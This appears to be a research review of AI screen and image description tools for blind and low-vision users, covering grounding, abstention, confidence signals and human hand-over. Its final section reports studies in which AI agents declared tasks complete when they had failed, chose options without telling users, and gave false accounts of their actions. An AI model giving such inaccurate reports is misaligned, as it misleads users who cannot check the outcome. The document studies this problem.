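
Travel apps account for the whole difference. Across the other four app types, SeeR missed 96 actions and TalkBack missed 110. Many travel pages are web pages embedded in an app, and SeeR's snapshot left out some actions that were in the live accessibility tree. Capturing the page better might fix much of this. Until then, a traveller who hears the summaries has no sign that almost a third of the available actions are missing.

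After trying SeeR, one participant worried that a new user could hardly know whether a summary had left out something important. Others minded less because they could open a unit for the details, though this shows only what the snapshot contains.

#### The user study

Ten blind and low-vision people tried the screen readers SeeR and TalkBack on four short tasks in two shopping apps, such as finding the cheapest product. They completed 36 of 37 attempts with SeeR and 34 with TalkBack, taking an average of 38 seconds with SeeR and 58 with TalkBack. The interviewers had built SeeR, which may have made participants' feedback more favorable. Only one of the ten named TalkBack as their main screen reader, so the times don't show how SeeR compares with a tool that people know well.

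An accurate summary can still hide the word a user is listening for. The one failure with SeeR came when a participant had to find "after-sales order" on an account page. TalkBack announced "after-sales" as users swiped through the controls. SeeR had put it inside a broader unit about orders, so users had to guess that it was there.

Requests to the model for wording also took a median of 3.4 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the grouping. While SeeR rebuilds a page that has changed, it blocks navigation and plays a loading message. This makes users wait but reduces the risk that they act on an outdated description.

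### Coral: one sentence about what changed

Coral, a browser extension from Harvard University, focuses on what has just happened on a page, whereas SeeR describes what is there (*CORAL*, Kanchi, So and Gajos, 2026). When a shopper using Coral sets a filter or adds a laptop to the cart, they hear one sentence about the result, such as that the cart button now shows one item.

Coral monitors the page's code for anything that appears, disappears or changes, and records the user's recent clicks and key presses. If the user last pressed the "Add to cart" button, Coral can connect the new cart total to that action. It also collects the page's title, headings and main regions, and has Google's Gemini 3 Flash summarise a screenshot of the visible part. Notes on similar pages from earlier visits help it recognise common layouts. A filter discards changes that seem unimportant. Gemini then combines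 the remaining evidence into one sentence, which Coral puts in a live region so that the user's screen reader speaks it. Coral plays a ticking sound to signal that it has detected a change and is processing it.

When only text has changed, Coral prioritizes the literal difference. The final prompt also tells the model to treat such differences as concrete evidence and never to let notes from earlier pages override the current page's content.

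Other parts of the design still allow the model to invent details. One prompt includes the page's web address and an instruction to describe the page's "likely navigation structure" in a sentence. Coral saves the answer and reuses it whenever the page changes, so a plausible guess can become evidence for later sentences. The final prompt includes instructions to use plain words and vary sentence openings, but none to quote labels exactly. Limiting the answer to one sentence also forces the model to leave things out.

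#### What happened in the mock shops

Eight blind and low-vision people tried Coral in a remote session of about an hour. The researchers had built two online shops that worked alike but had different layouts. Each person added products to a cart, changed a quantity and checked out, first in one shop with only their screen reader, then in the other with Coral. The researchers varied which shop came first, but Coral always came second because people might have carried habits learned with Coral into the session without it. Everyone had therefore already practised the tasks before using Coral, which may explain part of any improvement.

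After each condition, participants rated on a five-point scale how well they could understand changes without exploring the page again. The average rating was 1.4 points higher with Coral. Five participants spent less time and effort checking the results of their actions, and some of them stopped checking altogether. One participant explained that after they added a laptop, Coral's message meant they didn't have to go to the cart to check that it was there.

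Whether that helps users depends on how often the messages are right. If users catch half of the errors, as assumed earlier, an uncaught error can do up to 38 times as much harm as a correct description does good before the total harm outweighs the benefit. If they stop checking and catch none, the limit falls to 19 times. The time they save adds to the benefit, but Coral would have to be more accurate to be as safe as before.

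The paper and its appendices report no test of how many of Coral's sentences were true or complete. Interviewers asked participants how much they trusted the descriptions, but the answers don't measure accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that Coral can hallucinate, omit things and tie statements to the wrong evidence. They could have counted these errors fairly easily, because they built the shops and could have recorded what was in each cart at every step.

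#### True sentences that did not help

Several problems arose even when Coral's information was correct. Nearly all participants who changed the quantity of a product wanted to hear the new quantity. When one participant raised the number of laptops from two to three, Coral said that the cart showed the laptop and a new subtotal of $2,836. The participant had to work out from the price whether the change had succeeded. Coral's sentence could score 1 for faithfulness even though it left out the new quantity.

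At the checkout, Coral referred to "shipping method options". One participant searched the page for "method" and found no match. The participant still appreciated having a word to search for, but would have found the section sooner if Coral had used the page's label. Kanchi and colleagues suggest giving both the familiar name for a feature and the exact text on the page, so that users can recognise it and find it.

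Another participant emptied the cart while trying to increase a quantity. Coral reported the change correctly, but the participant ignored the message and still believed the cart held the extra item. Most of Coral's earlier messages had confirmed things this person already expected. Better grounding would not have prevented the mistake, because the message was already correct. A different sound for unexpected results or fewer messages about expected ones might have helped.

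The researchers tested all of this in two controlled shops, and did not test changes that the user doesn't trigger, such as a session timing out. Real websites also often make many small changes at once. Coral would have to pick out the important ones, and if its filter wrongly discarded a message, the user would not know it was missing.

### When the tree is wrong or empty

Grounding makes a description match its source, so if the source is wrong, the description will be wrong too, and users may find it harder to doubt. If the bank's tree still listed the leftover Edit button, for example, a grounded description would even link to it.

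Missing data is more common than a leftover button. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, analysed almost 50,000 Android screen captures from a 2024 collection. Of the elements that needed a written description because they had no visible text, such as images and icon-only buttons, only 57.3% had one. For input controls, including text fields, checkboxes and switches, the figure was 27.2%, or 31.0% if hint text inside the field is counted.

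These figures overstate the problem in some ways. Some of the images were probably decorative and needed no description, and TalkBack can sometimes take a name from elsewhere in the app's data. But the figures also understate the problem because they measure only whether a description exists, not whether it's correct. About 2% of the descriptions were placeholders. The collection also contains apps that researchers chose for demonstrating tasks, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think are probably better maintained than most.

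The accessibility tree may show that a switch is on without showing what it controls. If a model fills in the name "monthly" from the surrounding text, that name is a guess, even though the state comes straight from the tree.

Some elements aren't in the tree at all. On 59% of the iPhone screens in the Screen Recognition study, at least one visible element had no match in the tree, and 4% of the screens exposed no elements. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes the same problem on Apple computers, where several built-in programs, most notably System Settings, draw controls with no corresponding accessibility tree. To recover them, its developers used a program that finds elements in screenshots.

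*LUMOS* (2026), a system for AI agents, makes this a general policy, using the interface's own structure where it exists and visual methods where that structure fails. Software can easily detect an empty tree, but not one that lists an outdated price. Even a complete tree can mislead. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that dialogs and other layers often stack several clickable elements, and that a snapshot of the tree may hide important controls or list them in a confusing order. Its solution is to combine the tree with a screenshot.

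*Tactile* (2026), another agent system, proposes checking the tree against recognised text and the picture. For the bank transfer, software could compare the amount in the tree with the digits on the screen and check further if they differ. This would catch many outdated prices but help less with icons, which have no text to compare. The sources can also agree on an error, such as a stale balance shown by the bank's app itself, which would appear in both the tree and the picture.

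When the sources disagree, the software still has to select one. The earlier tests with altered code and blurred screenshots showed that neither should always take priority. A description could give both values and where each came from, but this would make the answer longer.

### Repairing the app or interpreting it afterwards

Many of these difficulties would disappear if developers supplied complete and correct data. In WebAIM's survey this year, 83.9% of respondents expected more from better websites than from better assistive technology, compared with 68.6% in 2009 and 85.9% in 2024. Among those who were dissatisfied or only slightly satisfied with their screen reader, 29.8% chose better assistive technology, compared with 15.2% of the others.

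The first argument for repair is that the bank's developer knows what the "monthly" switch does and can name it once for every customer. The screen reader then announces the name immediately, without sending a private screen to another company or risking a new error each time. Developers can also decide what users need to hear. One participant in the Screen Recognition study rated a social media app 5 out of 5 with ordinary VoiceOver and 4 with Screen Recognition. The app's developers had arranged each post so users could move through posts quickly, while Screen Recognition also read out the number of likes and other details. Xiaoyi Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who understand their content still create the most accessible experiences. Hu and colleagues reach a similar view after building SeeR, and urge app designers to supply the grouping themselves and keep it up to date.

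Another concern is that automatic fixes let companies avoid fixing accessibility problems themselves. Some website owners install "overlays", programs that try to repair a page as it loads by adding alternative text or changing colours. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that overlays can conflict with screen readers, hide lasting problems and create a false impression that a site meets accessibility standards. The paper's own assistant, AskEase, gives step-by-step guidance and leaves the page unchanged, so the user can still check the advice against the original interface, which isn't possible when a tool rewrites the page.

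The main argument for tools that work on unrepaired pages is that repairs take too long. Detected errors on popular home pages increased this year, and someone who has to submit a form tonight can't wait for a new version of the website. Some apps no longer have anyone maintaining them, and others use toolkits, such as the Unity game engine, in which accessibility takes much more work. Public pressure may not help much either, because missing labels evidently did little to lower ratings in a 2017 collection of Android apps that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also analysed. Apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions on 17.6% of the elements that needed them, while those rated below 3.5 had them on 19.4%.

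People tried to repair inaccessible interfaces long before language models. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes Accessmonkey, which let users and developers share scripts that fixed web pages in the browser, and Social Accessibility, in which volunteers supplied missing information. These repairs were reliable because a person had written and checked each one, but every new page needed more work. *CodeA11y* (2025) describes Interaction Proxies, which replaced inaccessible controls in Android apps with accessible ones while the app was running. Such systems depended on volunteers to keep up with constant updates. A language model can work on any page immediately, but nobody has checked its output.

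Survey respondents had to choose the option with the bigger impact, and most of them also use AI for image descriptions, so the result doesn't mean that users reject such tools. A person can want the payroll company to label its buttons and still ask a model what the buttons do in the meantime.

Models can also help with repairs before an app reaches users. Zhong and colleagues intended ScreenAudit for app developers. *Early Accessibility* (2025) describes AltIcon, which uses an icon, nearby text and the code to suggest a label while the developer is still writing the app. The model may make the same mistakes as one that runs on a blind user's phone, but the developer sees the label first, knows what the button does and can correct it.

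That safeguard works only if the developer reads the suggestions. A wrong label that the developer misses becomes part of the accessibility tree, where every screen reader will announce it and every grounded description will repeat it as fact.

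## Showing doubt, declining to answer and calling a person

When a description can't be based on reliable data, software can still warn the user that a specific statement is doubtful, either by comparing several answers or by having the model indicate what it can't determine. The user may then need to ask a person to resolve the doubt.

### Comparing several descriptions

Blind users already compare tools by hand. Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a web page that does it for them, described in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). The user supplies an image and a question, and the page collects answers from up to three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It can send the question to each model several times, because answers vary from one run to the next. It can also rephrase the question, which can change the answer.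 When the researchers asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it answered that they didn't really, but when they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

For their experiment, they kept the question fixed and ran each model three times, which gave nine descriptions per image. The page can present these in three styles:

- A list gives all nine descriptions in full.
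- A "variation-aware description" merges them into one text. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into single facts, groups those about the same thing and joins conflicting versions with "or".
- A "variation summary" lists what the models agree on, where they disagree and which details only some of them mention.

Users can also choose to hear how much support each version has. In one example, the merged text describes a coffee table with a marble, glass or wood top. Five of the nine descriptions had marble, three had glass and one had wood. All three "glass" answers came from Claude, so someone who had asked only Claude would have heard "glass" all three times and might have felt sure it was right.

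Fifteen blind people who regularly used screen readers, some with light perception, tested the page. The researchers chose nine difficult images, six from the VizWiz collection of blind people's photos and three from Reddit. They included maps or charts that models tend to misread, poor photos, and images that raised questions of taste. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning a claim that was probably false, impossible to verify from the image or a matter of opinion. Each person judged three images with a single description, three with the list, and three with the merged description and summary together.

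| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. But nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and more false ones, so the share of errors that participants caught did not necessarily rise 4.9 times. The lower rate of false alarms is better evidence that the method helped, because it shows that participants had not simply become suspicious of everything. Leaving aside opinions and irrelevant comments, 5 of the 23 flags (22%) were wrong with a single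 description, compared with 13 of 104 (12.5%) with the merged description and summary.

When people had only one description, they had little basis for judging its reliability, and more than half of their flags were complaints about missing detail. One participant considered the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it sounded factual and contained no words like "perhaps", but that description had some of the most serious factual errors in the study. When participants had several descriptions, inconsistency prompted nearly all of their flags.

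The lower reliability ratings were reasonable for these images, which the researchers had chosen because models struggle with them. The study included no set of easy images, so it can't show whether people would keep trusting accurate descriptions. Some differences between the models' descriptions are harmless, but one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

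But a detail that only one model mentions can also reveal an omission by the others. One participant learned this way that the dragonfly in a photo was out of focus, and said he would probably have missed it if he had used only ChatGPT. On the bank's transfer screen, the error message about the security code might appear in one description out of nine. A filter that hid poorly supported claims to save listening time would then remove the error message, which is the information the customer most needs.

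Eleven of the fifteen participants ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the list too much to take in, since a screen reader user has to remember each description while listening to the next. The summary solves that problem, but it takes nine requests and a merging step, which cost more and take longer than one request. A customer who used the method on the bank's screen would also send an account number to three companies.

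### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the bank's customer asks two models whether the "monthly" switch is on, and each model gets such questions wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. So they agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong 0.01 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.2% of the time.

If the errors overlap, so that one model is wrong in half of the cases where the other is, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases. Each model alone is wrong in another 5%, so both are right in the remaining 85%. When the models agree, their answer is wrong 0.05 ÷ 0.90 = 5.6% of the time, more than four times as often as when their errors are independent.

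| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 850 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

When more of the models' errors overlap, the models disagree less often, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement. But comparing the models now exposes only half of each model's errors instead of nine-tenths.

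Models' errors on screens probably overlap a good deal because they have common causes. If software shrinks a screenshot before sending it to two models, both lose the same small switch. In the earlier tests with altered page code, all seven models often repeated the same false wording, so any two of them could easily have agreed on it. Errors from repeated runs of one model are likely to overlap even more, as Claude's three glass tables suggest. A developer can reduce the overlap by giving one model the screenshot and another the accessibility tree, if the tree contains the switch's state.

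Errors on yes/no questions are particularly hard to catch by comparing two models, because two wrong answers always match. If both models misread an amount of $250, though, one may answer $280 and the other $205, which exposes the error. An average error rate can also hide where the errors fall. If most transfers are one-off payments and both models tend to answer accordingly, they will be right about nearly every repeat-payment switch that is off but often wrong about those that are on.

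### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt without a second opinion by answering that it can't tell, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the description of the bank's screen had included "I can't tell whether the monthly switch is on" instead of "This is a one-off payment". Faithfulness would rise from 5 ÷ 8 to 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, if the tester doesn't count the admission as a statement. Coverage would stay at 0.5, but the customer would know what to check before pressing Confirm.

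Models seldom decline to answer unless prompted to. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment, 87% of whom used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to check whether an answer was right.

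The researchers then tested twelve small open models on tasks based on the survey. One task used 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. For each video, the researchers wrote questions about how things looked, where they were, and what the video did not show. The seven models that could process video scored 56% to 78% on appearance but 8% to 18% on the unanswerable questions. For example, a model replied "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video did not contain the answer.

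These low scores may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the instructions for writing unanswerable questions included examples such as "Is there an X in the image?" and gave "not enough information" as the only correct answer, although a plain "no" would often be sensible. Still, the parcel example is a clear case of guessing. Telling the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary helped all of them, but most still scored no more than 50%. Two improved much more, but they also gave that reply to questions they could have answered.

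In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, by the journalist Hildebrandt (2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said of the results that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". However, the tests scored whether answers were right, not how certain they sounded.

Newer commercial models have the same weakness. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, wrote 300 test questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. Across their full collection, about half of the unanswerable questions concerned a detail too small or too low in resolution, like a switch in a shrunken screenshot. The researchers asked the models each question directly and, separately, asked them whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, yes or no.

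| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions caught by the yes/no check | Answerable questions the check wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

The check's false alarms matter more in daily use than in this test. Suppose only 50 of a user's next 1,000 questions are unanswerable. GPT-5.4 mini's check would catch about 45 of them, but it would also reject about 94 of the other 950. Two out of three refusals would be unnecessary, and users who noticed this might stop taking refusals seriously. Claude Haiku 4.5 would reject well over half of the questions it could have answered.

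He and Chen also examined the internal activity of two small open models just before they answered. A simple classifier could use this activity to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a score of about 91 out of 100, even though the models then answered nearly everything. The researchers suspect the models did this because training mostly rewards producing an answer. When the researchers trained the same models to choose between answering and abstaining before writing anything else, the smaller model's accuracy at this choice rose from 57% to 86%.

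Most developers of accessibility tools can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to rely on instructions, whose effect is hard to predict. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three small open models on questions whose answers weren't in the images. Adding an instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. Two of the models refused more often when the instruction came before the question, and the third when it came after.

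A refusal also doesn't prove that the model detected the missing evidence. A vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised the smallest model's refusals by 41 points, while the instruction about evidence, placed in the same position, raised them by 27. Even an instruction to refuse dangerous requests raised them by 13 points, although the questions were harmless. Some responses from models with extra training in refusing contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, so a listener who stopped the speech early might hear only one of them.

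A useful refusal in a screen description would therefore be limited to one fact and give a reason. If the customer hears that the "monthly" switch is too small to read, they can capture only that part of the screen and ask again. Refusing to describe any of the page would also withhold the five facts that the model got right.

Companies' choices strongly influence how often models abstain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of the models the firm compared. Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall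 from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are about factual knowledge, not screens, and a model that declines to guess a historical date may still guess whether an on-screen switch is on or off. They do show that answering more questions correctly and guessing less are separate qualities, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for the share of questions it answered correctly.

### Warnings and confidence displays

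Many products warn users that AI can make mistakes. Such a warning applies equally to every sentence, so the customer can't tell from it that the "monthly" switch needs checking.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students given the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning followed its diagnostic advice about as much as those given no warning. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

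Specific help worked better. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In a study of three kinds of task, telling people where the AI tended to fail helped them detect its errors. A comparable warning for screens might be "This tool often misreads small switches", spoken only when the description mentions a switch.

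None of the 18 studies focused on blind users, who may have no way to follow up on a warning. Most of the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it. So when an intervention failed, people may have ignored it, or they may have believed it but been unable to find the error.

Many of the displays in this research are visual. A program can highlight doubtful words in colour, which a sighted reader can see at a glance. Explanations of image models often use heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced an answer. Sakib and colleagues point out that these exclude the people who depend most on the description.

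Speech can carry some of the same information, but each signal takes time. Chen and colleagues let their participants compare four ways of indicating support in the merged description:

| Style | Example | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Count for each model | "marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini)" | 5 |
| Percentage | "marble (56%)" | 4 |
| Words | "marble (moderately supported)" | 2 |
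| No indicator | "marble or glass or wood" | 4 |

People who liked the counts valued knowing which model had produced each version, though one noted that a listener has to keep track of them all. Several found the words ambiguous. Four participants preferred no indicator because the text flowed more naturally, and the "or" in that text still reveals the disagreement. The researchers didn't test the indicators separately, so these results show which style people liked but not which helped them catch the most errors.

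A percentage can also mislead. "Marble (56%)" means five of nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that there is a 56% chance the table is marble. Likewise, "100%" on the bank's switch would mean only that the models agreed. In the example with overlapping errors, 5.6% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

Hedging has a similar problem, because listeners take it as a sign of error. One participant distrusted a description because it said that something "appears to be" a baseball card and then named the team without any qualification. If a model hedges on things it gets right and states its errors flatly, as with the Taylor Swift chart, its wording leads people to trust the errors. NVDA used to begin every description with "Could be", which avoided this but didn't show which descriptions were doubtful.

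Chen and colleagues suggest that future tools could use a lower volume for poorly supported claims, or a vibration for conflicts, but they tested neither. Most of their participants were content with text. One strongly disliked other kinds of signal after struggling with a Seeing AI feature that turns brightness into sound. Text also works on a braille display, which can't convey volume or pitch.

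A description could limit the extra listening by mentioning doubts only where they matter. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed wanted a short description first, with an option to hear more. For the bank's screen, the short version might be "One-off payment, but the models disagree". The doubt has to be in the short version, since a customer who doesn't hear it has no reason to ask for more.

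### Handing over to a person

When AI answers conflict or the AI declines to answer, users can tell that they need better evidence, which often only a sighted person can provide. Like the interviewees described earlier, participants in the Be My AI study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medical information. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees said that when the AI was "acting weird" about a document or money, they gave up on it and called a human volunteer.

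The best-known services for calling a person are Aira, which charges its users, and Be My Eyes, which is free to users and connects blind people with sighted volunteers over live video. The Be My Eyes app also includes Be My AI. Chen and colleagues note that human help isn't always available and that models respond faster. Once someone answers, the user still has to explain the task and help them find the right part of the screen.

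If the helper sees the screen through a phone camera, the user again has to aim and focus the camera. Sharing the screen directly avoids this but exposes whatever else is on it, including any messages that arrive during the call. To protect the customer's privacy, software could send the helper only the "monthly" switch and its label, without the payee or account number. But then the helper couldn't mention the error message that the customer doesn't know about.

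The agreement calculation gives some idea of when a call is worthwhile. Suppose two models agree that the bank transfer is a one-off payment. If they are wrong and the customer notices after one extra payment, the mistake ties up or costs $250. With independent errors, the expected loss is 1.2% of that, or about $3, and many people would reasonably skip the call. With overlapping errors, it is about $14. If nobody noticed for a year, the eleven extra payments would total $2,750, and the expected loss would be about $34 with independent errors and $153 with overlapping errors.

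Software that suggested calling a person whenever the two models disagreed would do so 180 times per 1,000 questions if the models' errors were independent, and 100 times if the errors overlapped. It would miss the questions that both models got wrong, which number 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. For payments, medicines and legal forms, a tool could therefore suggest a human check even when the models agree, but it would have to do so sparingly to keep the description worthwhile.

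The wording of the user's question can also affect the helper's answer. In one of the interviews described earlier, an Aira agent agreed with an AI's mistaken description of a braille book. A helper who hears "The AI says this is a one-off payment, is that right?" may also agree. To answer "Is the monthly switch on or off?", the helper has to look at the switch. "Is there anything here I should know before I press Confirm?" gives them a chance to mention the error message.

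## When the model also gives instructions or acts on the screen

A bank customer who is wrongly told "Press Confirm to send it" still has to find the button, and the screen reader will announce that the button is unavailable. An agent that presses the button for the customer removes this check, because it acts on its own reading of the screen. The same model usually also reports the result, so if it misreads a switch, it can make a wrong payment and then tell the user that all went well.

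### A purchase, step by step

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study participant who asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products shared the lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the alternatives, which included other flavours and better-rated products. If the agent had then placed the order, the participant would have bought that product without being told there was a choice.

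The agent starts by reading the search results, where it can misread a price or miss a product. In the same study, an agent added the "cheapest" item to a cart without first sorting the results by price. The shopper hasn't heard the list, so they wouldn't notice a cheaper bottle further down the page.

When an agent chooses a product without mentioning the alternatives, the user may miss them even if everything the agent says is true. "I've added lemon sparkling water for $1.29" may be accurate, but a shopper who would have preferred lime has no reason to ask about other flavours. Default settings cause the same problem. In another of Peng and colleagues' examples, an agent booking a flight from San Francisco to Austin kept the website's default date, travel class and number of travellers without asking.

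Next, the agent presses "Add to cart" and later "Place order". It may press the wrong control, or the right one may have no effect because the shop first needs a delivery time. The shop may show an error message that the screen reader doesn't announce.

Finally, the agent reports the result. If it says an order is complete when it isn't, a sighted shopper can see that the checkout page is still open. A blind shopper hears the same sentence as after a real order and may discover the mistake only when nothing arrives. Blind users might never discover other false reports. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent reported that it had changed a slide's background to purple when the background was light blue.

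### How often agents wrongly report success

The most direct figures come from a one-week field study in which four blind and low-vision people used an agent for their own web tasks. Peng and colleagues built the agent on TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension, with GPT-4 as its default model. The participants made 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, and the agent reported completing 484 of them. Two annotators then checked the screenshots and logs.

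| What had happened when the agent reported completion | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had done the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| It had failed | 113 | 23% |
| It had proceeded although the request lacked important details | 107 | 22% |
| It had picked one of several matching options without asking | 75 | 15% |

The researchers counted the last three rows as inaccurate, which makes 61% of the completion reports wrong. But in 182 of those cases the agent picked an option without asking, and some users may have been content with its choice. If only outright failures are counted as inaccurate, 23% of the reports were false. If the 182 cases are excluded from the total, 113 of the remaining 302 reports were false, or 37%.

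In follow-up interviews, the researchers found that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants hadn't known they had a choice. It isn't clear how the researchers counted these cases, because the interviews covered three ambiguous tasks per person, or 12 in total, and 95% isn't a possible share of 12. One participant said they wouldn't have known about the equally priced products without the interview.

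Two studies from 2026 tested newer agents on computer tasks that blind people do, but neither gives the rate at which the agents wrongly said a task was done. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, and with GPT-5 it fully completed 52.5% of them. This rate covers only the tasks people were willing to hand over. Some avoided banking and passwords, or stopped trying a type of task after repeated failures.

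Some of OLLA's failures would be hard to notice without sight. When asked for Arial in size 14, it sometimes changed the font but not the size. It sometimes chose a standard setting such as "Narrow" when asked for custom margins in Word. In one case it wrongly reported that Word had no matching option for custom margins. A false report like this can make someone give up on a task they could have done.

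OLLA also missed final steps. When a user asked it to save a file as a PDF, it found the export option and selected PDF but never pressed "Save". The *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) describes the same failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often did everything except press "Save", "Apply" or "Submit". Sonnet completed 78.3% of 60 everyday tasks when it could use a mouse and keyboard, but 41.7% when it had to work by keyboard with a screen reader running. The blind and low-vision people in the study looked for confirmation, such as "Saved" or "Added to cart", before they considered a task finished.

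Researchers have measured false completion more directly in tests without blind users. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of six agents that worked from text ended at least 99% of their runs by declaring the task complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed. Error rates on ordinary websites should be lower.

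*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 tasks that a system of several agents had failed. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success. This is the share of failures that came with a false report, whereas a user who has just heard "Done" needs to know how many such reports are false. The answer depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent reports all its successes correctly and also reports success for 89% of its failures. If it succeeds 52.5% of the time, as OLLA did, about 45% of its success reports are false:

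(0.475 × 0.89) ÷ (0.525 + 0.475 × 0.89) ≈ 0.45

If the model succeeds 90% of the time, only 9% of its reports are false, even though it is no better at reporting its failures. Newer models may therefore give more trustworthy reports simply by failing less often. But users who have heard many correct reports may stop checking them.

Agents make false reports partly because they treat finishing the steps as proof of the result. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that completed a plausible series of actions and declared success without checking the saved file or setting. Coding agents do this too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

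Agents also struggle to report that a task can't be done. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the best result on impossible tasks was 25%, by GPT-5.2. The paper interprets this as a sign of "hallucinated success", but the figure doesn't show how many of the other attempts ended with the agent falsely reporting success.

### Insight: acting by voice command

*Insight*, the Android assistant described earlier, lets people control a phone by speaking. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the screen's elements and the user's words, then replies with a sentence for the assistant to speak and a list of actions, such as pressing a button or typing text. The service carries out the actions in order. To prevent the model from inventing controls, its instructions require it to give the position of each element it selects.

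The design makes two kinds of error harder to notice. The instructions tell the model to say little when it acts, which saves time but leaves less room to mention alternatives. The model also writes the spoken sentence in the same reply as the actions, before the phone has done anything, so "Okay, going to Network and internet" describes a planned action. In the paper's example, a description of the new screen follows, so the user has a chance to notice if the phone opened the wrong one.

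Eleven sighted students tried Insight and TalkBack while looking away from the phone. They had to turn up the media volume and find out what was in an Amazon shopping cart. Insight cut completion times by 26% to 29%, and all the students said they would prefer it for daily use. The study measured speed and preference, but not how often Insight pressed the wrong control or gave a wrong answer.

The comparison also favours Insight, because the students didn't have the practice with TalkBack that a blind user would have. Neither task required choosing between products or doing anything hard to undo, so the study could not have revealed problems like those in the sparkling water purchase.

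### AskEase: telling the user which keys to press

AskEase, the assistant in *From Struggle to Success*, is an NVDA add-on that uses GPT-5 to give instructions, which the user carries out. When the user asks a question, AskEase sends the model a screenshot with the current element outlined in red, that element's data, and relevant software documentation. The user moves through the instructions one step at a time with keyboard shortcuts. If a step doesn't work, the user can ask for revised instructions, and AskEase also sends the recent key presses and NVDA's spoken responses.

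Unlike Insight's users, AskEase's users can check a control before they activate it. If AskEase tells someone to move to "Place order" and press Enter, NVDA announces the control before they press Enter, provided the developer has labelled the control.

Twelve blind people each tried two unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with AskEase and two with their usual tools, such as search engines or chatbots. They correctly completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools, and reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. The study measured whether people reached the right result, but didn't count wrong instructions.

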